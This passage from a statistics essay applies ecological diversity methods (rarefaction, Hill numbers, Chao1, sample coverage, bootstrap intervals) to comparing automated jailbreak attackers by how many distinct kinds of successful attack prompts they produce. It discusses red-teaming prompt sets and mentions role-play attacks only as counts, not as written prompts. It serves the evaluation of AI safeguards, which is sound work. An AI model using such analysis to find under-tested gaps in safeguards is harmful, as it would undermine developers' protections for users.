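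At orders 1 and 2, A has higher diversity at every sample size because half of B's prompts are of a single type. Those rows are more useful to a developer who worries about an attacker repeating itself, and the first row is more useful to one who wants as many different attacks as possible.

### Interpolating and extrapolating Hill numbers

Hurlbert's formula handles only the number of types. Chao and colleagues extended it to Hill numbers of every order. Let F<sub>k</sub>(m) be the expected number of types that occur exactly k times in a sample of m. Each of those types has the share k/m, so the Hill number at size m is

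$$D_q(m)=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(\frac{k}{m}\Big)^{q}F_k(m)\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

with the usual limit at q = 1. For m below n, the same kind of counting as in Hurlbert's formula estimates every F<sub>k</sub>(m) from the observed cluster sizes. At q = 0 the result is Hurlbert's formula itself. At q = 2 it is the exact formula for the order-2 Vendi score, with matching types in place of squared similarities.

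The worked example compares spiders from two sets of forest plots. In one set, researchers had cut the bark of the hemlocks and left the trees to die, and in the other they had felled the hemlocks and removed them.

| | Dying hemlocks, 168 spiders | Felled hemlocks, 252 spiders | Felled hemlocks, reduced to 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species (order 0) | 26 | 37 | 31.7 |
| Order 1 | 12.1 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
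| Order 2 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

Reducing the larger sample by a third cuts the species count by 14%, the order-1 number by 4% and the order-2 number by 1%. The felled plots still have more species and the plots with dying trees still have the higher order-2 number, so the difference in sample size did not cause the ranking to change between orders. However, the confidence intervals overlap at all three orders.

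Extrapolation runs the curve the other way, to samples larger than n. For the number of types this requires an estimate of how many types the sample missed. Common types carry almost no information about that, since any sample would include them. The information is in the rare ones. If f<sub>1</sub> types occur once (singletons) and f<sub>2</sub> occur twice (doubletons), a standard estimate of the number missed, called Chao1, is

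$$\hat f_0=\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Many singletons (types seen once) and few doubletons (types seen twice) suggest that many types are still unseen. The estimate of unseen types is a lower bound on average, because a sample gives little information about types so rare that hardly any of them appear in it. Chao and colleagues therefore trust extrapolated counts only up to about double the original sample size.

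Estimating the total number of species from a sample can work well. Gotelli and colleagues describe 20,225 records of New England ants, which include 127 species. The estimate for the whole region is about 135, and independent evidence supports the difference, since eight further species live in suitable habitat in neighbouring New York and Quebec. But the extrapolated curve reaches 135 only at more than 70,000 records.

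Jailbreak-R1's 79 successful prompts are the opposite case, because they fall into 78 clusters, of which 77 are singletons and one is a doubleton. The Chao1 estimate is about 3,000 unseen types, and its standard error, by the usual formula, is also about 3,000. Chao and colleagues suggest comparing samples up to the size of the largest one, or to double the smallest if that is larger. For sets of 79 and 976, this would mean extrapolating Jailbreak-R1's curve to about twelve times its sample size. For counts of types, 158 prompts, or double its sample size, is a more sensible limit.

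Higher orders are easier to extrapolate because they depend less on what the sample missed. At order 2 the only unknown is the chance that two prompts match, and a sample of any size estimates this without bias. Chao and colleagues consider extrapolation to unlimited sample size safe at orders 1 and 2. At order 1, their estimator uses singletons and doubletons to add the entropy of the unseen types. With B's expected counts at n = 200, the estimator raises the order-1 number from 18.7 to the true value of 44.7.

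B is an easy case, though, because all its rare types are equally common. The generator with a million rare types from the section on the Vendi score has an order-1 number of 17.3 at n = 1,000 and 43.8 with unlimited prompts, but the same estimator gives about 26 for the unlimited value. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) points out that many different communities are consistent with the same sample, so extrapolation rests partly on assumptions that can't be checked against the sample. Gotelli and colleagues accordingly limit the advice on order 1 to data that are not sparse. A prompt set made up mostly of singletons is sparse, so even order 1 is better extrapolated only a short way.

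### Sample coverage

At 200 prompts, A has produced nearly everything it can, but B has not. Expected sample coverage, the share of the generator's probability that belongs to types already seen, is 0.98 for A and 0.59 for B.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate coverage from the sample alone while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good later published it:

$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

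This works because, when one prompt is removed from the set, its type is new to the remaining n − 1 only if the prompt was a singleton. The share of singletons therefore estimates how often a further prompt brings a new type, which is one minus the coverage. B's 200 prompts contain about 82 singletons on average, which gives a coverage of 1 − 82/200 = 0.59.

Chao and the ecologist Lou Jost refined the estimate by using the doubletons as well:

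$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1+2f_2}.$$

For B the two estimates agree to two decimal places, but they differ more in small sets. The ten prompts in the first example have two singletons and no doubletons, and Turing's estimate for them is 0.80. *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages* (Chao, Kubota and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the refined estimate for sets without doubletons, which is 0.84 here.

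Coverage is much easier to estimate than the number of unseen types. Types that together make up 1% of the output lower coverage by at most 0.01, whether there are a thousand of them or a million.

### The case for equal coverage

Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, proposed comparing samples at equal coverage instead of equal size. For A and B, this means keeping all 200 of B's prompts and reducing A to about 44 prompts, where its coverage is also 0.59. B then has 92 types and A has 30.

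Their main argument is that comparing samples at equal size compresses the ratios between type counts. If a second generator has 100 equally common types, twice as many as A, the expected counts at 50 prompts each are 32 for A and 40 for the second generator, a ratio of only 1.24. At equal coverage C, the counts are 50C and 100C, so the ratio is always 2. The compression at equal size is greatest in small samples because every curve starts at one type for one prompt.

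The compression can be large in real data. Chao and Jost reanalysed beetle data from two forest sites at Osa in Costa Rica. The old-growth site had 112 species among 237 beetles, and the second-growth site had 140 species among 976.

| Comparison | Old growth | Second growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beetles | 112 species from 237 | 140 species from 976 | 0.80 |
| Equal size | 112 species from 237 | 70 species from 237 | 1.60 |
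| Equal coverage (0.65) | 112 species from 237 | 31 species from 56 | 3.58 |

The second-growth site leads in the raw counts. The old-growth site leads at equal sample size, and its lead more than doubles at equal coverage. Neither 1.60 nor 3.58 is the ratio of the two sites' true richness. The equal-coverage ratio is 1.36 at a coverage of 0.30 and 2.56 at 0.55, and it is constant only when the two distributions have the same shape, as with the 50 and 100 equal types. The choice between equal size and equal coverage makes less difference when samples are nearly complete. In a comparison of birds in woodland and heath, the ratio is 1.55 at equal size and 1.73 at equal coverage.

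Chao and Jost also argue that their method throws away less data. Its advantage is that it takes less data to find the right ranking, although it can keep less of a given sample. In the beetle example, it keeps 56 of the second-growth beetles instead of 237. For prompt sets A and B, B overtakes A at equal size only at about 83 prompts from each. At equal coverage, B overtakes A at 0.525, which takes about 37 prompts from A and 52 from B. According to Chao and colleagues, when the curves show counts of types, the equal-size and equal-coverage curves cross the same number of times, and reaching a given crossing always takes smaller samples at equal coverage. This isn't guaranteed for orders 1 and 2. In the spider data, the order-2 curves don't cross at equal size but cross twice at equal coverage.

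Two samples with equal coverage can contain very different shares of their types. At a coverage of 0.59, A's sample contains 59% of A's types, but B's contains only 18% of B's types, because one common type supplies most of the coverage. Chao, Kubota and colleagues define a completeness for every order q, in which each type counts in proportion to p<sub>s</sub><sup>q</sup>. A's completeness is 0.59 at every order, while B's rises from 0.18 at order 0 to 0.59 at order 1 and 0.998 at order 2. If a developer had already blocked B's common type, the sample's coverage of the prompts that still worked would be only 0.18.

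Developers can compare samples at equal size to estimate how many kinds of attack to expect from a fixed number of prompts. To compare them at equal coverage, they count the kinds found once each sample accounts for the same share of its generator's output, which is closer to comparing the generators themselves.

Some prompt sets are too sparse to compare at equal coverage. By the refined formula, Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes have a coverage of about 0.026, and doubling the sample would raise this only to about 0.05. A single prompt from a generator with 39 equally common types has a coverage of 0.026, so equalising coverage could mean reducing the other attacker's set to one or two prompts. Gotelli and colleagues advise using at least 20 to 50 individuals per sample, and preferably many more, to compare rarefaction curves meaningfully. Comparing at equal size is the only practical choice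 until Jailbreak-R1 has produced more successes.

### The dispute over discarding data

Most critics of rarefaction are in microbiology, where researchers identify bacteria from DNA sequences. The number of sequences can differ a hundredfold between samples in one study. Researchers often dealt with this by drawing one random subsample of the same size from each sample and analyzing only the subsamples.

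In *Waste Not, Want Not*, McMurdie and Holmes (2014) named this practice rarefying and called it statistically inadmissible because it throws away valid data and the random draw adds noise. In their simulations, analyses of rarefied data were less accurate at grouping samples from the same kind of community and at finding which bacteria differed between groups. They recommended statistical models that use the full counts and account for sample size.

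Schloss (2024) replied in *Rarefaction Is Currently the Best Approach to Control for Uneven Sequencing Effort in Amplicon Sequence Analyses* that rarefaction means repeating the draw many times and averaging the results, not rarefying once. In tests on data from twelve published studies, rarefaction was the only method that removed the effect of uneven sample sizes on the usual diversity measures. The advantage was clearest when one treatment group had systematically larger samples than the other. Red-teaming comparisons usually have this imbalance, because the more successful attacker supplies the larger set. In a second paper, Schloss reran the 2014 simulations and identified eleven design choices that could have affected the result, including the removal of the smallest samples.

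The complaint about noise applies to a single draw. One random subsample of 50 from 200 of B's prompts typically differs from the average count by about three types, which is half of A's lead at that sample size. Averaging many draws can make this error as small as the analyst needs, and Hurlbert's formula removes it.

Averaging only partly answers the complaint about lost information. Every prompt contributes to the average, but the average still describes a sample of the smaller size. An analyst who has 200 prompts from B and 50 from A and compares them at 50 will find A ahead, and that comparison alone doesn't show B's long tail. The analyst can see that B's curve is still climbing by plotting it up to 200 prompts.

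Willis (2019), in *Rarefaction, Alpha Diversity, and Statistics*, argues that researchers should estimate the diversity of the environment, correct for the types the sample missed, and include the uncertainty of each estimate in the comparison. In Willis's view, reducing every sample to the size of the smallest only makes them all equally wrong. The argument is persuasive where a good estimator of the population value exists, as it does for diversity of order 2. For the number of types, researchers can often estimate only a lower bound, and comparing two lower bounds can give the wrong ranking. Gotelli and colleagues recommend estimating the population value if the curve has levelled off by double the sample size, and otherwise comparing samples at equal size or coverage.

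Red-teamers can also generate more prompts, an option most field ecologists lack. Chao and Jost suggest sampling each community until it reaches a chosen coverage, so that no data has to be discarded. The number of attempts this takes depends on the success rate. At 79 successes per 1,024 attempts, Jailbreak-R1 would need about 12,700 attempts to match S-GFN's 976 successes.

### Rarefied Vendi curves

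Chao and colleagues note that in theory any diversity index can have a rarefaction curve, because an analyst can always resample. For the Vendi score, the analyst chooses a size m, draws m prompts at random without replacement and computes the subsample's score, then repeats the draw perhaps 100 times and averages the scores. Doing this at a range of sizes gives a curve for each attacker. The analyst then compares the heights of the curves at the same m, which can be no larger than the smaller set.

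Chao and colleagues' definition at order 1 is the exponential of the expected entropy, so the closest equivalent for the Vendi score is the exponential of the average log score. Averaging the scores directly gives a slightly higher figure. Either method is fine if the analyst uses it for every attacker. Order 2 requires no resampling, because the exact formula from the section on the Vendi score gives the average of the subsamples' inverse scores when m replaces n and the full set's average squared similarity, U, replaces E[k²].

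The smaller set has only one subsample of its full size, the set itself, so its scores don't vary at that size. This lack of variation comes from the resampling and doesn't measure how different another 79 prompts from the same attacker would be. A later section on confidence intervals covers that question.

The random draws should reflect how the prompts were produced. Rarefaction assumes independent sampling, but eight attacks on the same harmful request, as in Tava's experiment, are probably more alike than eight attacks on different requests. Ecologists have the same problem with plants, which grow in clumps, so they treat the plot as the unit, record which species occur in each plot, and rarefy the number of plots. Gotelli and colleagues explain that treating individuals from clumped plots as independent overestimates the number of species expected in a smaller sample. A red-teaming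 analyst can likewise draw whole requests, each with all its attacks.

A rarefied Vendi curve still measures variety only at the order of the score. If an encoder gave prompts of the same type similarity 1 and prompts of different types similarity 0, the Vendi scores of A and B would match the order-1 row of the earlier table, and A would lead at every size. Those curves alone would not show that B overtakes A in the number of types.

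### Similarity and the need for discrete types

Ecologists have their own way of letting types resemble one another. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring Diversity*, start from the shares p<sub>i</sub> of the types and a table Z of similarities between them, with 1 for identical types and 0 for types with nothing in common. The average similarity of a random individual to type i is (Zp)<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> Z<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>j</sub>, which is high for types that are common or resemble common ones. Their diversity of order q is

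$$D_q^{Z}=\Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

If all types are unrelated, (Zp)<sub>i</sub> is just p<sub>i</sub> and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number. Two equally common types with a similarity of 0.5 have (Zp)<sub>i</sub> = 0.75, so their diversity is 1/0.75, or 1.33, at every order. The Vendi score of the same two types is 1.75 at order 1 and 1.6 at order 2. The two measures differ at order 2 because the Vendi score squares the similarities, and Leinster and Cobbold's measure also gives 1.6 if Z contains the squares. The two families therefore share a rarefaction formula at order 2, but their figures are not comparable with each other.

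Similarity is harder to include in the estimate of coverage than in the diversity measure. Turing's method depends on repeats, and free-text prompts hardly ever repeat word for word. If every prompt is its own type, all n are singletons and the estimated coverage is 0 for every attacker. The slope of a Vendi curve can't replace this estimate. For a count of types, the slope is the chance that the next prompt is new, but the slope of the Vendi score has no such meaning because a prompt that is 0.7 similar to an earlier one is neither new nor a repeat.

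An analyst who wants equal coverage must therefore first decide which prompts count as the same type, for example by clustering the pooled prompts once. With these labels fixed, the analyst can count singletons and estimate coverage, then choose subsamples of equal coverage and compute any diversity measure on them, including the Vendi score or Leinster and Cobbold's diversity.

The coverage estimate is only as accurate as the labels, and labelling errors tend to create singletons. In DNA data, a misread sequence can look like a species that occurs once, which inflates diversity estimates. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) corrects for this by replacing the observed number of singletons with an estimate of the true number. A similar problem can arise in a prompt set when a density-based clustering program leaves some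 prompts outside every cluster as noise. Counting 30 such prompts in a set of 200 as separate types lowers the estimated coverage by about 0.15 compared with assigning them to existing clusters.

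## Applications: rarefied comparisons of language-model outputs

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) used coverage-based rarefaction to compare the claims that language models make about the world and to test whether people who rely on these models see a narrower range of claims than people who search the web. Their samples are far larger than a typical red-team prompt set, and none of their models changed during sampling, two advantages that red-teaming comparisons often lack.

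### Claims at equal coverage

The 27 models came from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), with release dates from late 2022 to 2025. Wright and colleagues gave each model 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. Some topics were general, such as democracy or nuclear weapons, and others were people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered every prompt twice, once from memory and once with relevant web text added (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A language model then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, or about 41 per response.

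Wright and colleagues treated claims with the same meaning as one type. For each new claim, a program found the six most similar earlier claims and tested whether any of them both implied the new claim and was implied by it (mutual entailment). The new claim joined the cluster of its best match, or started a new cluster if nothing matched. Cosine similarity alone would not have been enough, because the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory has a similarity of 0.94 to its negation. The researchers then measured diversity by the Hill number of order 1.

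Every model received the same number of prompts, but the researchers argue that comparing the results directly would favor the less varied models. A sample of a few thousand claims may capture nearly everything a repetitive model says about a topic but miss much of what a more varied model says, and so understate the more varied model's diversity. For each topic, they therefore estimated the coverage of every sample with Chao and Jost's formula and reduced all the samples to the lowest coverage among them.

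Their argument holds for comparing the models themselves, but using the lowest coverage makes the scores depend on which models are in the study. Adding one model with lower coverage would reduce the other models' samples and change their scores.

The web-search baseline, which was up to 40 Google results per topic, had much lower coverage than the models. Wright and colleagues therefore ignored it when they set the common coverage, and rarefied it only on topics where it exceeded that level. On the other topics, they compared search at a lower coverage than the models, which should lower its score. Search still averaged 3,110 effective claims, 19% more than the 2,621 of GPT-5, the most varied model. They call the gap a lower bound, which is reasonable, although a ranked list of results is not a random sample and its coverage does not refer to a clear population.

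Diversity rose from one release to the next in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. In a regression across models, answers from memory averaged 940 effective claims, and RAG added 657. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored 219 higher and large models 186 lower. RAG increased diversity most for countries with varied search results. For five of eight countries, the claims that matched English Wikipedia were significantly more varied than those that matched the local-language version, and the reverse was not true for any country.

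When Wright and colleagues scored the same responses by average cosine similarity, most of these patterns disappeared, and neither RAG nor model size made a visible difference. This may be partly because they embedded whole responses instead of single claims. But average similarity also gives rare claims almost no weight, so it would miss extra variety among them even with perfect embeddings.

### What clustering errors do to coverage

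Wright and colleagues rated their clusters with a language model whose ratings they had compared with human ones. The clusters averaged 4.17 out of 5 for how well their claims belonged together. They also used the model to check unclustered claims similar to a cluster, and it classified 13.8% of them as belonging in that cluster. Clustering by embeddings alone missed only 0.4%, but the clusters were less coherent, averaging 3.48.

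The missed matches create false singletons. If a sample of 10,000 claims has 2,000 singletons and 13.8% of those belong in existing clusters, the estimated coverage is 0.80 when it should be 0.83. An error of that size does little harm if it is the same for every model. But a model that words the same claim in many ways may produce more false singletons, which raise its score both by adding types and by lowering its estimated coverage, so that rarefaction removes less of its sample.

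The claims are not independent draws either. Each response contains about 41 claims, and few responses are likely to make the same point twice, so it would be better to draw whole responses at random, as ecologists draw whole plots.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* compares language-model text at equal length instead. In its experiment, the small language model GPT-2 trained on its own output for nine rounds. In the first 13,000 words of each sample, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original. Its order-2 Hill number, however, was about 88% higher, because it relied less on the most common words. Researchers therefore still need to choose an order after equalising the samples, and a study that reports only order 1, as Wright and colleagues do, can't show when diversity falls at one order and rises at another.

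### How finely to divide the types

Coverage estimates depend on repeats, and what counts as a repeat depends on how finely the analyst divides the types. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, for example, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied which concepts one language model can convey to another in words, which meant finding the best possible prompt for each concept. They built prompts from units, short instructions that measurably change a model's behaviour, such as "no filler words". To estimate how many useful units they had missed, they treated units as species.

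For each of five benchmarks, the study collected 180 units in three runs. It grouped units into types by word overlap, the number of words two units share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. When units needed an overlap of at least 0.5 to count as the same type, nearly every unit was its own type, and the estimated chance that the next unit would be a new type stayed near 1. When an overlap of 0.25 was enough, the same units gave finite estimates of the total number of types, from about 191 on one benchmark to about 550 on another.

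The totals also depend on the generator. On one benchmark, the estimate was 337 types when a small model proposed the units and 1,061 when a more capable one did. The estimate of 337 is also unstable, since leaving out one run at a time gives values from 159 to 498.

Red-team prompts are usually longer than these units and vary at least as much in wording, so a strict threshold will often put nearly every prompt in its own type. Jailbreak-R1 comes close to this, with 79 successes in 78 clusters. Such a result can mean that the attacker can produce a huge range of attacks, or only that the threshold separates paraphrases of the same attack. An analyst can't tell which from the counts alone, but can learn more by loosening the threshold and reading the merged clusters. If coverage rises quickly and the clusters still make sense, the prompts differed mostly in wording.

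More elaborate estimators don't solve the problem of samples in which every item appears only once. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a language model knows but has not yet expressed, using a formula that combines the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on up to k times. If every item appears only once, the estimate of the unseen total approaches k times the number already seen as the extrapolation gets longer, so the analyst's choice of k determines the result.

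Very broad types cause the opposite problem. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) notes that published lists of language-model errors tend to have between 8 and 20 categories, even for collections of 10,000 to 300,000 failures. With so few categories, coverage is close to 1 for any sizeable sample and rarefaction changes almost nothing. The paper warns that the number of categories depends on how finely each list's compilers chose to divide the errors. It adds that a count at one sample size is not a discovery curve, which shows how the number of categories grows with the sample, and that nobody has yet measured this growth by subsampling the failures from one fixed use of a model.

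A sensible compromise for a developer is to define types by what would stop the attack. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it. Two differently worded role-play attacks then count as one type if the same safeguard blocks both.

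One prompt can also belong to several types, for example by combining role play with slang. Ecologists' methods for plots cover this case, with the analyst treating each prompt as a plot and recording every tactic it contains.

### Adaptive search

Rarefaction assumes that the draws are exchangeable, meaning the same prompts were equally likely to appear in any order. Prompts drawn independently from an unchanging attacker meet this condition, but prompts from an adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose the next prompts, generally do not.

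Suppose a search produces 100 prompts on each of ten themes, one theme at a time, and each theme has ten equally common types of its own. After three themes, it has produced 300 prompts of 30 types, with almost no singletons, so the estimated coverage is 1.00, even though the next prompt starts a new theme and is certain to be of a new type.

Rarefying the finished set is also misleading, because it samples at random from the whole search and so doesn't show what a shorter search would have found. A random 100 of the 1,000 prompts contain about 65 types, but the first 100 prompts the search produced contained only ten. Spangher and colleagues had a similar problem because their units arrived in groups, so they averaged their curves over 150 random orderings. They acknowledge that shuffling smooths the curve but doesn't make the draws independent.

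Software testers have the same problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to expose crashes and security flaws. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating each input as an individual animal and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. The share of singletons then estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path, and Chao1 estimates how many paths remain undiscovered.

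Böhme tested these estimates on a version of AFL, a popular fuzzer that saves inputs that reach new code and mutates them to make more. Each discovery changes the probabilities of later ones, which Böhme calls adaptive sampling bias. Böhme ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run. After one minute, the estimated number of paths was about seven times too high for one program and about 90% too low for another. The estimates came within 10% of the reference value within 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for the other two. Fuzzing of one program seemed nearly complete for the first 18 hours, until some runs suddenly found many new paths.

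Böhme concludes that the bias shrinks as testing goes on. But each run's bias was measured against its own estimate at 100 hours, so it had to reach zero by then, which weakens the evidence. For the program libxml2, the estimate at 48 hours implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but longer runs had found an average of 10,846 by 800 hours. Even if the bias does shrink, a fuzzer can try a million inputs in a few minutes, while a red-team comparison may have only a thousand prompts.

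Later work offers partial corrections. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) analysed how the chance of finding a particular error rises during a run and introduced two classes of estimators to account for this. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme found that the usual singleton-based estimate can also be too pessimistic. Their estimator had a fifth of its median error, and a tester who waited for the usual estimate to fall below a threshold would waste seven times as much time as one using theirs. But according to Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach.

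A simpler option for red-teamers is to repeat the whole search. Ten independent runs of an adaptive search are exchangeable draws, even if the prompts within each run depend strongly on one another. The analyst can then rarefy by number of runs, although ten is a small sample.

### An attacker whose training continues

Reinforcement learning changes how likely the attacker is to produce each type of attack at every update. Perez and colleagues' attacker, for example, drifted towards a single question about being invisible. Prompts pooled from a whole training run are therefore a mixture that no single version of the attacker would produce. If an attacker repeats one type of attack at a time and switches to a new type twice during training, each version produces one type but the pool contains three.

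The remedy is to stop training the attacker and draw a fresh sample from that fixed version. If the attacker also uses its earlier successes to generate the next prompt, the analyst has to reset that memory before each draw.

Li and colleagues offer a way to use prompts from a changing source. The tester chooses a fixed distribution P over test inputs. If an input x came from a different distribution Q, the tester multiplies any new failure it causes by P(x)/Q(x), so that inputs more likely under Q than under P count for less. The tester must know this ratio, and the ratio must have an upper limit. In red-teaming, P could be the untrained attacker's distribution of prompts. Drawing a random tenth of the prompts from the untrained attacker throughout training would keep the ratio at 10 or below, and if the attacker is a language model, the tester can get the probabilities from it. However,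 the result would describe the untrained attacker's repertoire, so types that only the trained attacker uses would barely count.

### Archives, success filters and deduplication

Some search methods keep an archive, which is a grid of cells such as combinations of risk category and attack style, with only the best prompt so far in each cell. If the cells are the types, every type in the archive occurs exactly once. The number of singletons, f<sub>1</sub>, then equals n and the number of doubletons is 0, so Chao and Jost's formula gives

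$$\hat C=1-\frac{n}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)\,n}{(n-1)\,n+0}=0.$$

The variant for sets without doubletons gives 2/((n − 1)² + 2), which is about 0.0003 for 79 prompts. Hill numbers of every order equal n, so they provide no information beyond the count of filled cells.

This zero comes from the rule for keeping prompts and carries no information about the attacker. Suppose two searches each fill 80 cells. One generated 5,000 prompts and hit every cell many times, so its coverage is close to 1. The other generated 100 prompts, and 65 of its cells received only one, so its coverage is about 0.35. Both archives contain 80 prompts and have an estimated coverage of 0. Distinguishing the searches requires a log of every prompt and its cell, and if the search is adaptive, estimates from the log are still subject to the bias that Böhme describes.

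Deduplication damages ordinary samples in the same way. On average, 200 prompts from a generator with 100 equally common types include 87 types, of which 27 are singletons, and the estimated coverage is 0.87, which is nearly correct. If the analyst keeps one prompt per type, the 87 that remain are all singletons and the estimate drops to 0. Researchers who want to publish a deduplicated list can avoid the problem by recording how many prompts each entry represents.

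A set of 79 unrelated prompts is good evidence of variety if nobody has deduplicated it. A generator with 1,000 equally common types would produce 79 prompts of 79 different types only about 4% of the time, and one with fewer types would do so even less often. If the set has been deduplicated, almost any attacker that can write 79 different prompts could have produced it.

Keeping only successful prompts is less harmful. If the attacker writes prompts independently, and the target model and the judge of success stay the same, the successful prompts are also independent draws. But they come from a different distribution, because each type's share also depends on how often it works. If 90% of an attacker's prompts are of a type that works 1% of the time, and the other 10% are of a type that works half the time, the second type makes up 85% of the successes. Coverage of the successes is therefore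 weak evidence of what the attacker writes, and the population of successful prompts changes with the target model.

The judge's mistakes also matter, because a harmless prompt wrongly counted as a success may look like a rare type, and a missed success may be the only one of its kind. Li and colleagues correct for such mistakes by obtaining trusted labels for a random share of the cases. In their test on records of coding agents, this reduced the trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but increased the sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943.

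### What to equalise

Red-teamers can compare attackers at equal numbers of prompts, queries or successes, or at equal coverage.

| Held equal | What the comparison measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts generated | Kinds of working attack from a fixed amount of writing | Combines success rate with variety |
| Queries to the target | Kinds of working attack from a fixed amount of access | Also depends on how the attacker spends its queries |
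| Successes | Variety among attacks that work | Ignores the cost of finding them |
| Coverage | Number of types behind an equal share of each attacker's successes | Needs repeated types and a stable source |

Comparing attackers at an equal number of prompts is different from comparing them at an equal number of queries to the target. One attacker may draft many prompts and send only the most promising, while another sends ten revisions of each prompt and learns from the replies. With 1,024 queries, the second attacker can work on only about 100 attacks. Equal queries are the fairer basis if access to the target limits testing, and equal prompts are fairer if the cost of running the attacker matters more.

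In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, the ranking of S-GFN and Jailbreak-R1 depends on what is held equal. S-GFN leads by 29 clusters at equal numbers of prompts but trails at equal numbers of successes. The two can't be compared at equal coverage because Jailbreak-R1's successes are too sparse.

Another approach is to estimate how often a further attempt would produce a new kind of working attack, counting unsuccessful attempts in the denominator. Li and colleagues give an extreme case in which 5% of sessions fail and every failure is new. Coverage of the failures is then always 0, but the chance that the next session produces a new failure stays at 5%. A developer deciding whether to continue testing needs the second figure.

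Jailbreak-R1 has 77 single-prompt clusters from 1,024 attempts, so about 7.5% of further attempts should produce a new cluster. S-GFN has at most 106 single-prompt clusters, so its rate is at most 10.4%. If it had 40, its rate would be 3.9%, and Jailbreak-R1 would catch up after roughly 800 more attempts from each, assuming both rates held. If S-GFN had 90, its lead would grow. The number of single-prompt clusters would therefore help researchers judge whether S-GFN's lead at 1,024 attempts is likely to last, and they can report it alongside the cluster count with no extra work.

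Coverage estimates fluctuate, so a red-teamer who checks the estimate after every prompt and stops the first time it reaches a target will tend to stop when it is high by chance. Li and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure that remains valid however often the tester checks it. In their coding-agent test, bringing that bound below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, even with every label correct, and few red-team prompt sets are that large.

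## Confidence intervals: what the bootstrap gets right and wrong

Even at equal n, one attacker can outscore another by luck, because a second set of prompts from either attacker would get a different score. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. When a measure has no simple formula for its error, the usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap:

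1. Draw n prompts at random from the set of n, returning each one before the next draw.
2. Score this resample.
3. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as the ends of the interval.

*Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated research ideas, cites textbook guidance that about 1,000 resamples are enough for this percentile interval. The bootstrap treats the prompt set as if it were the generator, and each resample as if it were a new prompt set. This works well for an attack success rate if the prompts are independent, because the resampled rates centre on the observed rate and vary about as much as rates from new samples would. Resampled diversity scores, however, do not centre on the observed score.

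### Copies that the attacker never wrote

A resample omits any given prompt with probability (1 − 1/n)<sup>n</sup>, or about 0.368 unless n is tiny. It therefore contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, and copies fill the other places. Each copy has a similarity of 1 to its original, so the resample is more repetitive than the set it came from, and it also has fewer types. Resamples of the 200 generator B prompts in the section on rarefaction contain only about 61 types, compared with about 92 in the original 200.

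The effect on the order-2 Vendi score is easy to derive. Let v be the observed inverse score, which is the average of all n² squared entries of the similarity matrix. A resample has its own n-by-n matrix. Its n diagonal entries are all 1. Each of its other entries compares two independent draws from the set, so it is equally likely to be any of the original n² entries, including the ones on the diagonal, and its expected square is v. The expected inverse score of a resample is therefore

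$$\frac1n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)v.$$

This is the formula for the original set-size bias with v in place of the population's E[k²], so the bootstrap applies the same bias a second time. With a population value of 20 and n = 100, the expected inverse score is 0.0595, which corresponds to a score of 16.8. Resampling raises the inverse to 0.0689, which corresponds to a score of 14.5.

A percentile interval can lie entirely below the estimate. Suppose every pair in a set of 100 prompts has the same similarity k, with k² = 0.05. The set scores 16.8, and any resample that repeats a prompt scores less. The percentile interval runs from about 14.0 to 15.0, which excludes both the estimate and the population value.

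A bootstrap interval can lie entirely below the estimate it accompanies. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) had volunteers guess the next letter of a sentence and calculated the entropy of the number of guesses. Their estimate is 1.201 bits per character, but their 95% interval, from 2,000 resamples of whole guessing sessions, is 1.102 to 1.192. They repeated the calculation after discarding different shares of the worst sessions, and in seven of twelve cases the estimate lay above its interval. They attribute the low bootstrap values to small samples, which is correct but incomplete, and the interval still needs correcting.

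One fix is to draw larger resamples, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) does for the Fréchet inception distance, an image-quality score that is too high in small samples. It draws 15,823 images per resample to get about 10,000 distinct ones. The same method would only partly correct the order-2 Vendi score, because the resamples would still contain duplicates. Resamples of 158 from the 100 prompts would score about 15.3, still below 16.8. Larger resamples also vary less, which makes the interval about a fifth too narrow for most measures.

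### Correcting the location

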